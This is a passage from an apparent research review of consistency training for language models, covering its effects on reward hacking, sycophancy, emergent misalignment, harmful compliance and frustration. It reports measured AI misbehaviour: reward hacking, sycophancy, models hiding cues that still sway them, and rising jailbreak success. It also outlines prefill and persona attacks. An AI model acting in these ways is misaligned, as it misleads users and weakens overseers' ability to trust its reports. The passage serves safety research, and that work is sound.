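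The results also depend on the model. Across the five methods without cues, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani did not test BCT or ACT at that size.

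### Harmful compliance after training

Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, a test that scores how far a model complies with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One passage in the paper's appendix describes this as a gain in safety, but the main text treats lower scores as safer.)

This is a warning that a method can reduce the misbehaviour a developer is monitoring while increasing another kind. It is weaker evidence about the effect of consistency itself, because any further fine-tuning might have the same effect, and the paper gives no comparison scores without a consistency method. The average after BCT was only 0.015, but models that can barely answer exam questions may be equally bad at answering harmful ones.

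### Picking the best answer, or changing the training text

Self-confidence and diverse decoding generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when this kind of selection favours misbehaviour. Let $S(y)$ be the score of an answer $y$, and let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is a case of misbehaviour. If the method picks the best of $k$ independent answers, the selected answer $Y^*$ is a case of misbehaviour with probability

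$$\Pr(Y^* \text{ misbehaves}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\big(\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big)\big]$$

The maximum of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. So if $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, selection with a larger $k$ either raises the rate of misbehaviour or leaves it unchanged. If $\eta$ never increases as the score rises, a larger $k$ cannot raise the rate and may lower it.

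For example, suppose the model misbehaves in 50% of the answers that score in the top half and 30% of those in the bottom half. The misbehaviour rate for a random answer is then 40%. The best of three answers comes from the top half with probability 7/8, which raises the rate to 47.5%. With many candidates, the rate approaches 50%. The proposition concerns the answers selected for training, so it does not by itself predict how the trained model will behave.

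In practice, selection seems to explain little. When Africa and Mani sorted answers by score, the rate of misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 percentage points from the best-scoring tenth to the worst. They also varied the number of candidates while training one Llama model that had learned to reward hack. The table gives the change in its reward hacking, in percentage points, from a starting rate of 22.8%.

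| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

For all three methods, the improvement was the largest or close to it with one candidate, when there is nothing to select. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in distribution, in which the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. They define this shift as the KL divergence of the training answers from the model's own distribution, but do not test whether a larger shift brings a larger change in behaviour.

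As a baseline, they also fine-tuned each model on its own most likely answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so those improvements do not require a consistency method. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, whereas four of the five methods without cues increased it by 4 to 8 points. Selection or refinement may therefore contribute to sycophancy, though only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the baseline in a direct comparison.

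Reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same average rate, but only reward hacking fell. This difference is hard to explain as sharpening, in which training makes common behaviour more common and rare behaviour rarer.

Africa and Mani propose instead that consistency training removes brittle misbehaviour and strengthens stable misbehaviour. As evidence, they report that the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares two models, not two versions of a prompt. The sycophantic models had also been trained for ten passes over about 20 similar examples, which could by itself explain why their answers followed a rigid template.

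### What carries over to rate matching

None of the seven methods matches rates, so the experiments don't test RMCT directly, but the calculation at the start of this section applies to it. If a model misbehaves more often on the reference prompt than on the cued one, RMCT rewards it for misbehaving more.

The proposition about selection does not apply to RMCT, which uses every sampled response. The shift in training text may also matter less, because RMCT trains on the model's current responses and penalises large changes. But that shift seems to have caused much of the improvement in reward hacking, so a developer should not expect the same improvement from RMCT.

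The two targets also differ when misbehaviour is equally common with and without the cue. BCT still trains on the bad answers. With accurate estimates, RMCT gives every response a reward of zero and leaves the misbehaviour unchanged, but with small samples the bias in its reward makes common traits more common. If the reference rate is 78% and the developer samples only four responses per prompt, the cued rate would drift to 100%. With 128 responses, it would settle at about 78.4%.

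Nobody has reported running RMCT on models trained to misbehave, so it is unknown whether matching one trait would affect others, such as compliance with harmful requests.

### Spreading good behaviour to other prompts

Consistency training works much better when the reference is known to be good. One such case arises from inoculation prompting, a way of fine-tuning on harmful data without making the model harmful in general. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to each training example, stating that the model gives bad advice on one topic. The model learns to associate the bad behaviour with that prompt, so restoring the prompt, or something like it, can bring the misbehaviour back.

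In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used BCT to remove this weakness. They inoculated three open-weight models, collected about 200 of each model's responses without the system prompt, and trained the model to give the same responses with it. Models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports had given misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. BCT reduced this to near zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead gave only a partial improvement.

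The effect extended to prompts absent from training. For the sports models, paraphrases and indirect versions of the system prompt produced misalignment at most 3% of the time. A prompt describing the model as malicious and evil produced it roughly 11% to 17% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for the original models. The test was small, with eight questions and five responses each, according to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

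A reader of the post asked whether the model might learn to ignore all system prompts, regardless of content. The reply conceded that the model might ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and suggested adding an explanation of the refusal to the training answers. A system prompt is an instruction, so treating it as a cue to be ignored means deciding whom the model should obey.

### Where matching internal activations failed

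The same research team compared BCT with three methods that match internal states: ACT, one that matches hidden states inside each layer, and one that matches attention weights. These methods worked well on sycophancy, where most of the prompt is the same with and without the cue, but did worse on three other problems.

In a persona attack, the prompt contains harmless facts about someone's life, and the model gradually adopts that person's identity. Training with BCT on facts about Hitler stopped this for all 44 personas tested. Matching the hidden states inside each layer also stopped it, but made the model worse at discussing harmless people. ACT's results varied by persona.

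In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. BCT eliminated the effect of these attacks, while the other three methods did not help. Gautam, Shah and colleagues explain that a language model processes text in order, so the added words cannot change its internal states at earlier positions. Those states already match, so the training has nothing to correct.

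Gemma models start to write as if distressed when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT almost eliminated this, but all three internal methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend BCT for failures that develop over a whole response, and internal methods for failures caused by a part of the prompt that can be removed.

They also tested whether training against one problem affected others, using Gemma 3 27B and three methods they had picked for their strong results. Lower numbers are better throughout:

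| Trained against | Cue following (untrained = 1) | Successful jailbreaks | Frustration (0–10) | Extra compliance after a prefill (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 |
| Sycophancy (hidden states) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 |

Training against jailbreaks made the model less sycophantic and less frustrated but did not reduce jailbreaks. Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%, probably because the model learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is good behaviour in some settings, and did the same with requests it should have refused.

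### The argument for optimising consistency anyway

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. They define a function $\phi$ that scores a group of related prompts and responses, for example 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how good the individual responses are and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. They argue that it is often easier to state how two answers should be related than to write the right answer.

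The first term is essential because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the best possible consistency score, and a model that avoids contradiction by never committing to anything may get it too. Pres and colleagues acknowledge these degenerate solutions, so they recommend combining consistency with ordinary training or limiting how far the model may change.

Their proposal goes beyond invariance. A model should also reject statements that contradict a fact it accepts, and its behaviour should match its own description of it. Checking these relations can expose an error, because a false belief may conflict with true ones. Testing whether a model ignores a cue can't expose errors this way, but a coherent set of false beliefs would pass both tests.

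Pres and colleagues also consider the danger that strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise tests and pursue bad goals more effectively. They reply that a consistent model able to describe its own behaviour should be easier to oversee. But that depends on which kind of consistency the developer trains. BCT, for example, made models less likely to mention cues that still influenced them, which makes oversight harder.

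### Choosing the reference

A consistency loss treats the reference as correct, so developers' values enter through their choice of reference. Developers who use the clean prompt as the reference assume that the model behaves well without the cue. A deployment-like prompt is instead meant to make tests show how the model behaves in real use, including its faults.

Imran and colleagues allow the use of the mean or minimum of several rates, but this still involves a judgment. If all versions of a prompt are equally common, matching the mean spreads misbehaviour evenly without changing the total. Matching the minimum reduces misbehaviour, provided that less of the trait is always better. That condition holds for compliance with harmful requests but not for agreement with the user, who is sometimes right.

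Using the minimum as the target also introduces a downward bias. Suppose two prompts both have a true rate of 10%, and the developer estimates each from 128 responses. The lower estimate will average about 8.5% because of sampling noise. If the developer recalculates the target from new samples at every step, training will keep pushing the rate down even though the prompts' true rates already match.

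A stronger model is not always a better reference. In one experiment, Africa and Mani replaced half of the training answers with answers from another model. Answers from a model of similar size roughly doubled the reduction in reward hacking, while answers from a much larger model nearly eliminated that reduction. Some of the reported reductions exceed the stated starting rate, so only the direction of this result is usable.

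Developers can also edit the reference. For the frustration experiments, the researchers adjusted the tone of the target responses before training the model on them, so the model learned their view of a suitable reply as well as its own clean behaviour.

### Keeping a consistent copy for diagnosis

Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards at the size the developer intends to deploy. Imran and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest training only a separate copy and using it to diagnose the main model, so that users never encounter any faults the copy develops.

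Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change its behaviour even without a consistency method, so the comparison also needs a control copy trained on pairs of clean prompts. Even with this control, agreement between the main model and the consistent copy would not show that either behaves well, because both could have the same fault.
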